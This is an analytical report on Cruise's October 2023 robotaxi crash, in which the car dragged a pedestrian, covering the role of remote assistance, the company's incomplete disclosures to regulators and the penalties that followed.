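| 1 | Minor fault that needs servicing | Finishes its shift | No recovery needed |
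| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes its trip, with tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base | Field staff, at the service facility |
| 3 | Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road and parks | Field staff |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses its backup system to slow gradually while steering away from high-risk areas | Field staff |
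| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane | Field staff |

In every state in the table that ends the trip early, the car stops itself and a field team collects it. Remote assistants do not appear in the table, which is good evidence that Cruise did not count on them to stop a faulty car. That was sensible, because the same fault might also cut the connection to Arizona.

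The table is weaker evidence about collisions. Cruise defined a degraded state as "the presence of one or more latched failures," meaning faults the system has registered and not yet cleared. A car in full working order that hits a pedestrian is not in any of the five states. The car on October 2 had no such fault when it began to pull forward, and entered a degraded state only later, during the dragging.

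Exponent also reproduced little else from the Safety Report, so the absence of remote assistants from this table does not show how Cruise treated them elsewhere in it.

A car's response to losing its connection would help show whether Cruise relied on remote assistance for safety. If Cruise's engineers were counting on a remote person to prevent injuries, losing the connection would itself be a safety fault, and the car should have driven more cautiously or stopped. The descriptions in the table are too general to show whether it would have. In the passenger plan, Cruise wrote only that its cars could use several cellular carriers and would stop somewhere safe if any part of the car had a problem.

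### What California's communication rule required

Cruise needed remote staff whether or not it counted them as a safeguard. Under the DMV rules in force in 2022 and 2023, a company deploying driverless cars had to certify that each car had a communication link to a remote operator. The link had to provide the car's location and status. It also had to let the operator and any passengers speak to each other if a failure endangered the passengers or other road users.

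The rules allowed, but did not require, a remote operator to be able to drive the car or bring it to a minimal risk condition. A company could therefore comply with an operator who could see where the car was and talk to its passengers but could not brake. This fits the degraded-state table, in which the car stops itself. Because of these rules, Cruise would have had a remote center even if its engineers did not expect it to reduce crashes.

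The rule also assumed that remote staff would be involved in dangerous situations, since it applied to failures that put other road users at risk. California therefore saw them as more than a convenience. But the rule protected pedestrians only indirectly, by making sure someone could find out about such a failure.

It is also unclear which Cruise staff were the "remote operators." In a footnote to the passenger plan, Cruise told the CPUC that only customer support and OnStar counted as remote operators under the rule on recording conversations with passengers, because no other team spoke to passengers remotely. The rule therefore did not cover the assistants who answered the car on October 2. The footnote does not show which team Cruise had named to the DMV.

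### What credit for remote help would have required

To support a claim that its remote assistants reduced the risk of a car dragging someone after a collision, Cruise would have needed to show that the car reliably contacts the center, that the assistant's screen shows the hazard, that the assistant has time to decide correctly, and that the resulting command controls the car. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step.

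For example, suppose the car contacts the center in 95 percent of such collisions. The hazard is visible in 80 percent of those cases, the assistant decides correctly and in time in 90 percent of the cases where it is visible, and the command then works 99 percent of the time. The assistants would prevent about 68 percent of the draggings (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.99). If the car always moves off before anyone can respond, the third figure is zero and the assistants prevent none of the draggings, however good the cameras and staff are.

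The fifth requirement is a measured success rate, because a company needs evidence for these percentages. The table shows how all five requirements apply to the dragging on October 2.

| Requirement | October 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that fires | Met | The car contacted the center after the collision |
| A view that shows the hazard | Unknown | A camera showed the pedestrian's legs, but the assistants may not have had a clear view of them |
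| Time to act | Unmet | The car moved about a twentieth of a second after stopping |
| Power to stop the car | Unknown | Some staff could disable a car, but perhaps not while it was moving |
| A measured success rate | Unknown | Cruise published none |

Remote assistance can't be credited as a safeguard against this dragging, because one requirement was unmet. The trigger also called for help without keeping the car still, and both were needed.

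Cruise wrote that a remote assistant could monitor the car's outside cameras and its lidar map and could "see what the Cruise AV sees." This is less reassuring when the car's own sensing is part of the problem. In this crash, the lidar had lost most of the pedestrian, so its map would have been of little use. The left-side camera had a much better view, but the published evidence does not show how prominently an assistant's screen displayed it in the first few seconds.

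The passenger plan has more detail on the power to stop the car than the two investigation reports do. Some experts on the Remote Assistance team took an extra week of classes on emergencies and hazardous driving, followed by five more weeks of mostly supervised experience. They could "change the autonomous state of the vehicle," which would include switching off automated driving, so Cummings's claim that the center had no stop button may be too strong.

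Cruise did not explain in the plan what this command would do to a moving car with nobody in the driver's seat, or how quickly it would take effect. In the guide's account of a traffic stop, the car switches to manual mode only after it has stopped. It is also unclear whether the assistant who first connected on October 2 was one of the experts or would have had to call one. The experts could also tell a car to pull over, but that would have been the wrong instruction that night.

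Cruise had some of the data it needed to estimate how often its assistants succeeded. It tested them on every type of request before they worked with cars on public roads, and it audited their sessions afterward. But success with blocked lanes would be weak evidence of how well assistants handled collisions, which are much rarer and harder to interpret. To measure that, Cruise would have needed to stage or simulate collisions. To show with 95 percent confidence that assistants succeed at least 95 percent of the time, for example, it would have needed 59 representative trials in a row without a failure.

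Whether remote staff deserve credit as a safeguard depends on the hazard. The claim that they reduced the risk of the car driving off during the rescue would have been much more credible. While firefighters worked around the stopped car, an assistant was connected and could hear them, and there were minutes in which to act. According to Cruise's guide, staff could also disable the car. A measured success rate was still missing.

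Better crash records would resolve some of the unknowns. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), a carmakers' trade group, proposed in comments to NHTSA on exemption petitions reporting a detailed timeline of any action by a human operator that affected a crash. It also listed signal delays and a poor field of view among the technical problems to report. For October 2, such a record could have shown what the assistants had on their screens and whether any of them tried to send a command.

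### Formal credit and practical reliance

A company may claim no formal safety credit for remote staff and still rely on them in practice when it decides to deploy driverless cars. Its managers may be more willing to launch if they know someone can talk to the police or deal with an unexpected problem.

In practice, Cruise relied heavily on the Arizona center. Without it, some cars would have stayed stuck behind obstructions, and a car that detected someone in its front seat would have had nobody to release it. Firefighters would have lost an important contact, and Cruise would have needed another way to comply with the communication rule.

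Most of this shows that the service depended on people, but not that they prevented crashes. That is hardest to judge when assistants confirmed what an object was. If the car stayed stopped until someone answered, an absent assistant would have caused only a delay. If it eventually proceeded on its own best guess, the assistants may have been preventing collisions that nobody counted. Cruise did not describe in the plan what the car did when no answer came.

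After a collision, Cruise's cars decided for themselves whether to relocate, and remote assistants could only react afterward, so it is hard to argue that Cruise was secretly depending on them to make its cars safe at that moment. Koopman's criticism that the car should have depended on them more fits the design better.

A company can reasonably argue for not counting remote assistance as a safeguard. If engineers show that a car is safe enough without it, any crashes the staff prevent add to the safety margin, and a lost connection does not undermine the safety case. This works only if the rest of the safety case holds without remote help. A company's driving record, for instance, already reflects any crashes its assistants prevented, so using that record as evidence implicitly counts their help.

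A company that relies on remote assistance without counting it as a safeguard in its safety case can also easily weaken it by accident. The company could double its assistants' workload, for example, without anyone having to revise the safety case. If the safety case did count them, the company would have to measure how well they perform and reconsider the claim when it gave each of them more cars.

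### What the missing safety case leaves open

The public record of the crash does not include a complete safety case for Cruise's driverless service, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Cruise counted remote assistance as a safeguard.

The published evidence also does not explain the reasoning behind the pullover, or show whether Cruise's engineers considered that a car might record the wrong side of impact and move with someone underneath. They may have judged this too unlikely to matter, which would be a poor estimate of risk. They may have expected a remote assistant to intervene, although the assistant would have had too little time. Or they may have overlooked it, which would be a gap in the analysis.

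Other companies had begun to explain their reasoning in public. In March 2023, Waymo published its method for deciding whether its cars were safe enough in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023). Its criteria cover how severe a conflict could be, the car's role in it, and whether the driving system is working properly. The last criterion is relevant to October 2, when a system with no detected fault made a dangerous decision. The paper describes a method rather than a completed safety case, so it is not evidence that Waymo had counted its own remote staff as a safeguard.

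GM similarly writes in *Building the case for AV safety* (2026) that it develops safety cases from early data collection through to the final product. That account concerns GM's newer driving technology and does not show what Cruise's engineers had assumed about the people in Arizona.

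## How news of the dragging reached Cruise's leaders and the regulators

The earliest evidence of the dragging was a recording, held at the Arizona center, of the car's first remote assistance session. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, watched it in the early hours of October 3 and saw the car stop, then drive forward another one or two car lengths. He posted this in the incident team's message channel at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, and told a colleague that the pedestrian had probably been underneath the car. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise filed with the CPUC, Wood's post was the first time the news went out across the company.

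By then Cruise had issued a press statement that did not mention the dragging. By noon the company had also briefed NHTSA and the DMV without mentioning the dragging, although more than 100 of its employees knew about it.

### Six hours without the key fact

Cruise's incident team rated the crash "Sev-1," for a minor incident, at 9:49 p.m. According to Quinn Emanuel's timeline, firefighters had started using heavy rescue tools to free the pedestrian nine minutes earlier. The team did not raise the rating to "Sev-0," for a major incident with at least a moderate injury, until about 11:30 p.m.

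A pedestrian pinned under a car is a major incident however it happened, so the incident team's not knowing about the dragging doesn't explain its low rating. The remote assistants knew the car had hit someone, and Cruise's first roadside contractors reached the scene five to ten minutes before the team chose the rating. Koopman found no explanation for the rating or for the apparent gap in communication between the remote center and the incident team.

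About 20 people joined the online "war room" at first. The upgrade in the incident's rating sent pages to up to 200 more, and Vogt arrived shortly before midnight. Cruise had a written plan for major incidents that assigned roles and set out what to do in each phase, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that the team had abandoned it as "too manually intensive."

The reports show no call from Cruise to emergency dispatchers, so Koopman recommends that remote assistants call them immediately whenever a collision may have injured someone.

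One of the roadside contractors also had evidence of the dragging, having taken more than 100 photos and videos. Some showed traces on the street that indicated how far the car had traveled after the impact. Contractors usually posted such pictures in a message channel, but someone told this contractor to bring the phone to a Cruise building instead. The contractor believed this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The pictures reached Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but Cruise could not tell which of them had looked at the pictures.

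The clearest evidence was a 45-second video from the car, with nine camera views, which showed the whole event. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the other data from the car.

Meanwhile, staff in the war room were concentrating on the press. Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car without mentioning the Nissan, and Cruise's 14-second clip showed that they were incomplete. Correcting them was reasonable, but Quinn Emanuel found that this effort took up almost the whole response. At 12:16 a.m., communications staff, who did not yet know that the car had moved again after stopping, drafted a line telling reporters that it "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian."

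Wood's discovery seems to have been partly luck. At 1:12 a.m. a government affairs executive asked Wood for a clip that ended as the pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car. Wood, who lives in the Eastern time zone, woke and replied at 3:01 a.m. Wood sent the clip 20 minutes later and then posted the message about the remote session. Quinn Emanuel describes no procedure that required anyone to check the center's recordings. Without Wood's message, Cruise's leaders might not have learned of the dragging until someone watched the full video.

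### What the leaders did with the news

Wood posted the message in a channel with 77 people, but the news still took time to reach the company's leaders. At 6:17 a.m., during a crisis meeting of more than 100 staff, an engineer privately asked Wood whether anyone had mentioned the second movement. "Not yet," Wood replied. "I will raise."

Gil West, the chief operating officer, passed the news to Vogt and five other leaders eight minutes later. Vogt responded by proposing a simulation of how the Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful." The senior leadership team discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m. and considered changing Cruise's public statement. One participant said the team left it unchanged because they thought editing it would hurt the company's credibility.

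Communications staff kept telling reporters about the "complete stop" well into the afternoon, and CNBC, ABC News and other outlets published it. Staff also kept showing reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. The head of communications, Aaron McLear, wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press." Another employee described the leaders as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner."

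The line about the stop was an honest mistake when staff drafted it, but senior communications staff knew it was wrong after the morning meetings. Smith considers this the worst part of Cruise's conduct and argues that the company misled the public, at some point intentionally. The messages support that view. Quinn Emanuel criticized the leaders for giving the press partial information, but its finding on intent concerns only Cruise's dealings with regulators.

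Some of the people who briefed officials said that they, too, had not known about the dragging beforehand. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, told the lawyers that he went into the DMV meeting unaware of it. The vice president for global government affairs said the same about the first briefing of the day, although Quinn Emanuel lists her among those at the 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting. Either she missed the discussion of the dragging there or her recollection is wrong.

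### The October 3 briefings

Cruise usually briefed officials by showing them a video and answering their questions. Several employees described the plan for October 3 as letting the video speak for itself.

Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that the staff knew the second movement was important. Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called it the "Biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would have to explain it. Wood prepared an explanation in case NHTSA asked. The group decided to show the full video instead of the 14-second clip so that nobody could accuse Cruise of "hiding the ball."

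The table shows what happened when Cruise contacted officials that day.

| Time | Officials | Video | Discussion of the second movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transportation adviser | Full video, with connection trouble | None; a Cruise executive said the adviser noticed it |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full video, but never clearly or completely | None |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Probably the full video, with connection trouble; the DMV disputes this | At most, a mention of a "minimal risk condition" |
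| 12:30 p.m. | CPUC analyst, by phone | None; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered it | None |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transportation agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times, without trouble | Officials asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

Cruise's plan depended on officials asking about what they saw, but NHTSA had already emailed questions that morning, before the meeting began. The agency requested details of how the car had moved "following impact" and asked whether the car's software or remote assistance could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. Cruise's staff had probably read the email, because their preparation notes mention its request for a video. Quinn Emanuel quotes the email but writes in its conclusions that questions about the dragging "never came" in the meeting. That may be true of the meeting, but it understates how much NHTSA had already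 asked.

Wood played the video for NHTSA two or three times over a home internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. At one point, according to at least two participants, Wood paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone at the meeting remarked that the last thing anyone would want was for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath, though participants disagree about whether Wood or an official said this first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already done so.

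Cruise's staff knew NHTSA had missed the second movement. They marked Wood's prepared explanation "[Not discussed]," and a Cruise lawyer who had attended told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. The lawyer expected the agency to ask about it after seeing the complete video, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. Sending it that day is good evidence that Cruise did not plan to hide the footage, but Cruise sent it without correcting the incomplete account its staff had just given.

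Cruise's staff prepared answers to 11 questions they thought likely to come up at the DMV meeting. None covered the dragging, even though Fenrick and Wood, who both attended, had discussed it that morning. The agenda linked to the 12-second clip, which stopped before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. All but one of the Cruise participants said that Wood had shown the full video. DMV officials said that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine which account was correct.

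Quinn Emanuel thought Wood had probably shown the full video but rightly called the dispute "beside the point," because Cruise should have described the dragging either way. Even if Cruise did mention a minimal risk condition, officials would have learned only that the car had sought a stable stop, not that someone was underneath it at the time.

Just after the meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that a "Bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in" to the second movement. Fenrick may have been worried about the regulators being misinformed or about their reaction when they found out. Either way, Fenrick, a senior lawyer, knew by early afternoon that the briefings had failed to convey the most important fact. Other employees recalled hearing that a participant was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed and said they had "dodged a bullet." These accounts are weaker evidence because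 some were secondhand. Cruise did not give the DMV the full video until October 13.

The 3:30 p.m. meeting went differently because the video worked. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood replayed the video up to half a dozen times. Cruise's staff answered truthfully when officials asked whether the pedestrian was under the car. Two of the four Cruise participants had never seen the full video before, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning."

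The reaction suggests that a clear showing of the video was enough for a viewer to notice the car had moved again. The comparison with the DMV meeting is imperfect, because the fire department had freed the pedestrian the night before and had more reason to wonder how the car had ended up there.

The repeated internet failures have drawn suspicion. In *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* (2024), a blog post written when Quinn Emanuel's findings came out, Koopman remarks that the internet repeatedly failed only for the regulators. But messages from that day support Cruise's account. Wood apologized to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" right after the DMV meeting, almost two weeks before the DMV accused Cruise of withholding the video. The mayor's adviser, who did not regulate Cruise, had the same trouble. The failures were probably real, but they can't explain Cruise's silence about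 the dragging, since an employee could have described the missing part of the video in one sentence.

### The written reports to NHTSA

Cruise had to update its one-day report to NHTSA after 10 days and again after 30. The instructions called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details." Cruise's first two reports left out both the pullover and the dragging.

A paralegal drafted the first report and told Quinn Emanuel that nobody had mentioned the dragging to him. The lawyers criticized Cruise for giving a paralegal this responsibility with little oversight. Koopman points out that this explanation is incomplete, because Fenrick and the communications director both approved a draft that omitted the dragging, hours after Fenrick had called the second movement the biggest issue.

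Cruise also edited the draft before filing it. The final version described the Nissan as "deflecting" the pedestrian instead of "launching" them, and added that the pedestrian had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane. These changes show that someone had considered how the report described Cruise's part in the crash. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after Cruise sent NHTSA the full video.

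Some employees argued that the narrative needed to cover only the collision. Quinn Emanuel rejected this argument because the instructions explicitly asked for what happened after the crash. The Cruise employee who had set up the company's NHTSA reporting system, and who was on vacation at the time, also thought the report should include the dragging.

The paralegal could decide alone whether to add anything in the second report. He asked three colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One answered no, meaning only that there was no medical news, but the paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates of any kind. The report said there were no updates and omitted the dragging, although Forbes had published a local politician's account of it several days earlier.

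After GM urged Cruise to be more complete, Bleich asked for the third report to include the dragging. One of Cruise's lawyers thought this was unnecessary because an upcoming recall filing would cover it. The report, filed in early November, described the car as "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary."

### Whether Cruise intended to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The lawyers thought it implausible that Cruise would send the full video to NHTSA while trying to hide it from the DMV. They also pointed to the open discussion with the city agencies and to internal messages supporting Cruise's claim that it had offered the video to the CPUC.

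This is a good argument against a company-wide plan to conceal the footage, but a weaker one against the narrower charge that some employees realized the regulators had missed the dragging and chose not to tell them. Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after the DMV meeting did not prove an intent to deceive "in the first instance." That leaves open what those employees intended afterward, when they had the information and time to correct the record.

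Federal prosecutors later charged Cruise with a crime over the written report, alleging that it gave NHTSA a false record with the intent "to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) that Cruise had accepted responsibility for the charge and agreed to pay a fine.

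The admission does not show that Cruise sabotaged the briefings. Prosecutors attributed the missing part of the NHTSA video to technical difficulties. Cruise also made the admission as part of a negotiated agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions, and the announcement does not identify which employees had the intent. On the written report, however, Cruise's admission carries more weight than its lawyers' earlier failure to find enough evidence.

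Quinn Emanuel wrote only that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's staff intended to deceive or mislead regulators, and that its review was continuing. Some press coverage made this finding sound firmer than it was. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the firm had found that staff "didn't intentionally deceive or mislead regulators."

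The full document is worth reading because it includes evidence for and against Cruise that short summaries tend to omit. In Cruise's favor, two government affairs employees resisted a senior colleague's proposal, made before anyone there knew of the dragging, to show officials only a short clip. The evidence against Cruise includes Fenrick's message about what the regulators had missed. Without such evidence, it is hard to judge whether the headline conclusions, that leadership was poor and intent was unproven, are fair.

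### What Quinn Emanuel left out

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers left out GM's internal discussions and wrote very little about GM's dealings with Cruise. Smith notes that they credited GM with urging Cruise to mention the dragging in the third NHTSA report but gave no names, quotations or other details. They wrote that Cruise "largely operates independently" of its owner.

Mathews describes closer contact, with Cruise reporting all major incidents to GM, and GM's head of product safety and one of its senior lawyers meeting regularly with Cruise's leaders. If Cruise followed its usual practice in October, GM may have known about the dragging well before it pressed for a fuller report. The Quinn Emanuel report does not establish when GM learned of the dragging, so it is unclear whether GM corrected Cruise promptly or only after the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits.

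Koopman identifies another gap in Quinn Emanuel's statement that it had found no other "Cruise employee" who accessed the remote center's data before Wood did. The remote assistants were contractors, according to both Koopman and Quinn Emanuel's own recommendations, so the statement does not rule out that they saw the recording hours earlier. Readers could easily take it to mean that nobody else had seen the data.

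Cruise told Mathews that the remote assistance staff involved in the response had the chance to go home to cope with the experience. If that offer came during the same shift, supervisors in Arizona knew the crash was serious, possibly while the incident team still rated it as minor. The offer does not show that they knew about the dragging.

Cruise apparently did not speak to the assistants until its internal review. Quinn Emanuel says this was "weeks later," though the interviews began on October 10, eight days after the crash. The lawyers counted the delay as a missed opportunity, along with the late alert about the full video and the slow use of the contractor's photos.

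They recommended that Cruise consult its assistants after a crash. They also suggested adding investigators or former police officers to the incident team, and making them employees instead of contractors so that Cruise could train and oversee them properly. They did not suggest making employees of the assistants, who see a crash before any investigator can.

Koopman recommends a more demanding procedure. The response plan would specify what information the remote center must give the incident team, the center would log these communications, and both would highlight any possible injury. This is better than telling the incident team to consult the assistants, because it does not depend on someone thinking to ask. The plan would be better still if it required someone to check the recording of the first session. Wood recognized the second movement from that recording alone, so a check on the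 night of the crash could have revealed it before Cruise issued its press statement at 12:53 a.m.

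## What the regulators acted on

Between October 2023 and November 2024, California's DMV and CPUC, NHTSA and federal prosecutors all acted over the crash. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties, all for leaving information out of its reports and briefings. Only the DMV's suspension and a software recall dealt with how the car had moved, and the documents for both don't mention the remote assistants.

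| Date | Action | Ground | Remedy | Role of remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles, misrepresentation and unreasonable risk to the public | No driverless operation until Cruise corrects the deficiencies | None in the orders |
| November 2, 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 systems during a NHTSA investigation | Defect in the collision software | Software update | None |
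| June 20, 2024 | CPUC accepts a settlement | Incomplete information and misleading public comments | $112,500 and extra reporting | Part of Cruise's first account of the crash |
| September 26, 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise agree to a consent order | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and two years of reporting | None |
| November 14, 2024 | Prosecutors announce an agreement with Cruise | False record given to NHTSA | $500,000 and three years of conditions | None in the charge |

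### The DMV's two orders

The DMV issued a separate suspension order for each of Cruise's driverless permits. The car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit, which covers service to the public. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for that permit lists one ground about safety and one about honesty.

The DMV acted on two grounds. The first was that Cruise's vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation." The car had tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath, which increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. The DMV concluded that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. The second ground was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the pullover at the October 3 meeting.

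The second *Order of Suspension* (2023) covered Cruise's permit to test cars without a driver. The crash had happened under a different permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might behave in the same way, and that they posed an unreasonable risk until it could judge their safety. It also found that Cruise's silence about the pullover put the public at risk, but it did not accuse Cruise of misrepresentation in this order.

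Cruise had to stop driverless operations immediately. It could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and left Cruise's permit for testing with safety drivers in place.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. To explain its basis, they quoted only the DMV's grounds for suspending Cruise's testing permit. Those passages include the DMV's concern about how the cars behaved around pedestrians, but not its blunter finding, under the deployment permit, that the cars were unsafe for the public.

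To recover its permits, Cruise had to address safety as well as disclosure. The Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the CPUC lists eight things the DMV wanted before it would consider reinstatement. Five were about safety: a root cause analysis, tested changes, a new analysis of hazards to vulnerable road users, updated training, and an assessment of whether the second movement was an unreasonable risk. Two were about why Cruise had not shared complete data and how it would do so in future. The last was a copy of everything Cruise had given NHTSA.

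There is also good evidence that the dispute over disclosure made the DMV's response harsher. On October 16, three days after the DMV received the full video, one of its officials told a Cruise employee that the department wanted to finish dealing with the crash before moving on to Cruise's "ramp up plan," so expansion was apparently still under discussion. A week later, a political consultant for Cruise heard from the governor's office that the DMV was angry because it believed Cruise had not shown it the whole video.

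Most likely, the dragging gave the DMV sufficient grounds to act, and the dispute over the video affected how severely it acted. With full disclosure, Cruise might have received a milder restriction, such as the fleet cut the DMV imposed in August after the collision with a fire truck. Quinn Emanuel's explanation is therefore partly right but gives too little weight to the safety finding.

DMV officials asked about remote assistance before they suspended the permits. On October 13, one official wanted to confirm that the car had stayed stopped until it connected to an assistant. Three days later, officials asked whether an assistant was connected when the car moved forward, and whether the car had decided to move on its own. Cruise answered yes to both. This may explain why the orders blame the vehicles and don't mention the assistants. The training updates the DMV required could have included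 the Arizona staff, but Quinn Emanuel's summary of the requirements doesn't mention them.

### NHTSA's investigation and the recall

NHTSA began with a broader question than the dragging. On October 12, an official told Cruise that the agency planned a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. Cruise's staff objected at a meeting the next day, saying the company had been cooperative. According to their notes, the official replied that many people at NHTSA were "concerned that you didn't stay stopped."

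NHTSA opened the investigation, PE23-018, on October 16. It covered two crashes that Cruise had reported and two incidents, found through public posts, in which its cars had encroached on people in crosswalks. The agency wanted to know whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general, including before a collision.

Cruise's recall addressed only what the cars did after a collision. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on November 2, covers 950 driving systems and locates the defect in the software that detects a collision and chooses the response. After some collisions, this software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise wrote that this could happen after a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

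Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a collision would be rare for any one car, but the danger becomes realistic as the fleet grows. If all 950 systems had driven 120 miles a day, they would have covered 10 million miles in about three months and 100 million in under two and a half years.

Cruise said that with the new software, the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. The company did not explain how long the car would have stayed there or what would have allowed it to move again, and nothing in the published description suggests that a remote assistant would have had to approve the move.

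The basic design also seems to have stayed the same, with the software classifying a collision and then deciding whether to stop or pull over. The update was meant to correct that decision in crashes like this one. If the software misjudged another kind of collision, the car could presumably still have moved without human approval.

Cruise had described a similar plan in a blog post on the day of the suspension. It wrote that it would add the crash to its simulations so that a car could "better determine if it should pull over safely or stay in place." Kong (2023) attached the post to sworn testimony for the CPUC, *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*.

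In the same post, Cruise defended the pullover by pointing out that California required its cars to be able to achieve a minimal risk condition. This defense is weak. In the CPUC's later paraphrase of the state's definition, a car enters this condition when its automated system fails or a human driver does not take over when asked. The Cruise car had registered no such failure when it pulled forward. Cruise also listed an immediate stop as one way to reach the condition, so the rule did not prevent the car from staying where it was.

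On October 3, NHTSA asked whether a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. Wood's "yes" at that day's meeting appears to be the only published answer. NHTSA made no finding on the matter in its later consent order or its summary of the investigation.

That summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), closed the investigation on January 14, 2025. The agency had analyzed 2,759 reports of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians or after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and five involved a collision with one. Three of the five collisions caused injuries, and NHTSA noted that the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five.

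Quinn Emanuel described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. NHTSA's count is higher, so either the two counts cover different cars or periods, or one of them is wrong. The higher count is a reason to be cautious about the claim that such collisions were almost unknown.

NHTSA said it closed the case because the recall was intended to fix the cars' behavior after a collision and because Cruise had stopped operating. It had opened the case to examine whether the cars were cautious enough in crosswalks, but it did not publish a conclusion on that question.

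### The CPUC settlement

The CPUC's case was about disclosure from the start. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) of December 1 ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties. The ruling alleged that Cruise had withheld the full facts for 15 days and then misled the public by claiming to have "proactively shared information."

The strongest legal ground was the CPUC's Rule 1.1, which forbids misleading the commission or its staff. A company can break this rule by leaving out an essential fact, even unintentionally, so Quinn Emanuel's finding that intent was unproven gave Cruise little protection.

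The CPUC also relied on a rule that companies must send it every report the DMV requires. This ground was weaker because of a gap in the DMV's rules. The DMV's crash form with a written narrative was only for cars operating under a testing permit. This car was operating under a deployment permit, for service to the public, so Cruise had to file only a general accident form, which has no narrative.

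Remote assistance became part of the case through Cruise's first description of the crash. Kong, a CPUC analyst, testified that a Cruise employee had said by phone on October 3 that the car "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance." The car did both, but the employee left out that it had then driven forward. Mentioning remote assistance made this incomplete account more reassuring, because listeners would probably assume that the car had stayed where it was until a person could help. The CPUC included the employee's description in its order but did not ask what the assistants had seen or could have done.

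To avoid a hearing, Cruise filed a *Motion for Alternative Dispute Resolution* on January 5, 2024, proposing a "collaborative dialogue" with the commission's staff. It also offered to pay $75,000 and to report more about collisions and minimal risk conditions. According to the CPUC ruling, the administrative law judge refused mediation a week later and asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise raised its offer to this amount, and a decision on June 20 accepted the modified settlement, according to the CPUC's *CPED Monthly Activity Report* (2024).

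This was the maximum penalty under the section of law that the judge used to calculate it, though Claims Journal (2024) reported it as the maximum the CPUC could impose. But the CPUC's December order had also cited a section that allows up to $100,000 per offense and another that treats each day as a separate offense. Fifteen days at that rate would have come to $1.5 million. The higher penalty is for public utilities and applies only where the law provides no other penalty, so Cruise could have argued that it did not cover a taxi service.

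The settlement also ended the best chance of an independent state inquiry. In comments published by SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, San Francisco had asked the CPUC to build a fuller record before settling. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation. Such an investigation could have sought the Arizona center's logs and testimony from the assistants whom Quinn Emanuel never interviewed, and might have shown the public when those assistants connected and what was on their screens.

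Settling with the CPUC could not by itself put Cruise's cars back on the road, because its CPUC permission depended on its DMV permit, which remained suspended. The Drive's headline, *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*, is therefore misleading about what the payment achieved.

### Federal penalties for the crash reports

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on September 26, 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. The agency asserted that Cruise's first two reports on the crash violated a reporting order issued by the agency under the federal vehicle safety law, because they omitted the dragging, which Cruise already knew about. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four about other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries.

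Cruise also had to write a plan for better reporting. It had to meet with NHTSA every 90 days, with GM representatives present, for two years, which the agency could extend to three. Every 90 days, Cruise also had to report where and how far its cars had driven, what software it had changed, which traffic laws the cars had broken, and how it assessed their safety.

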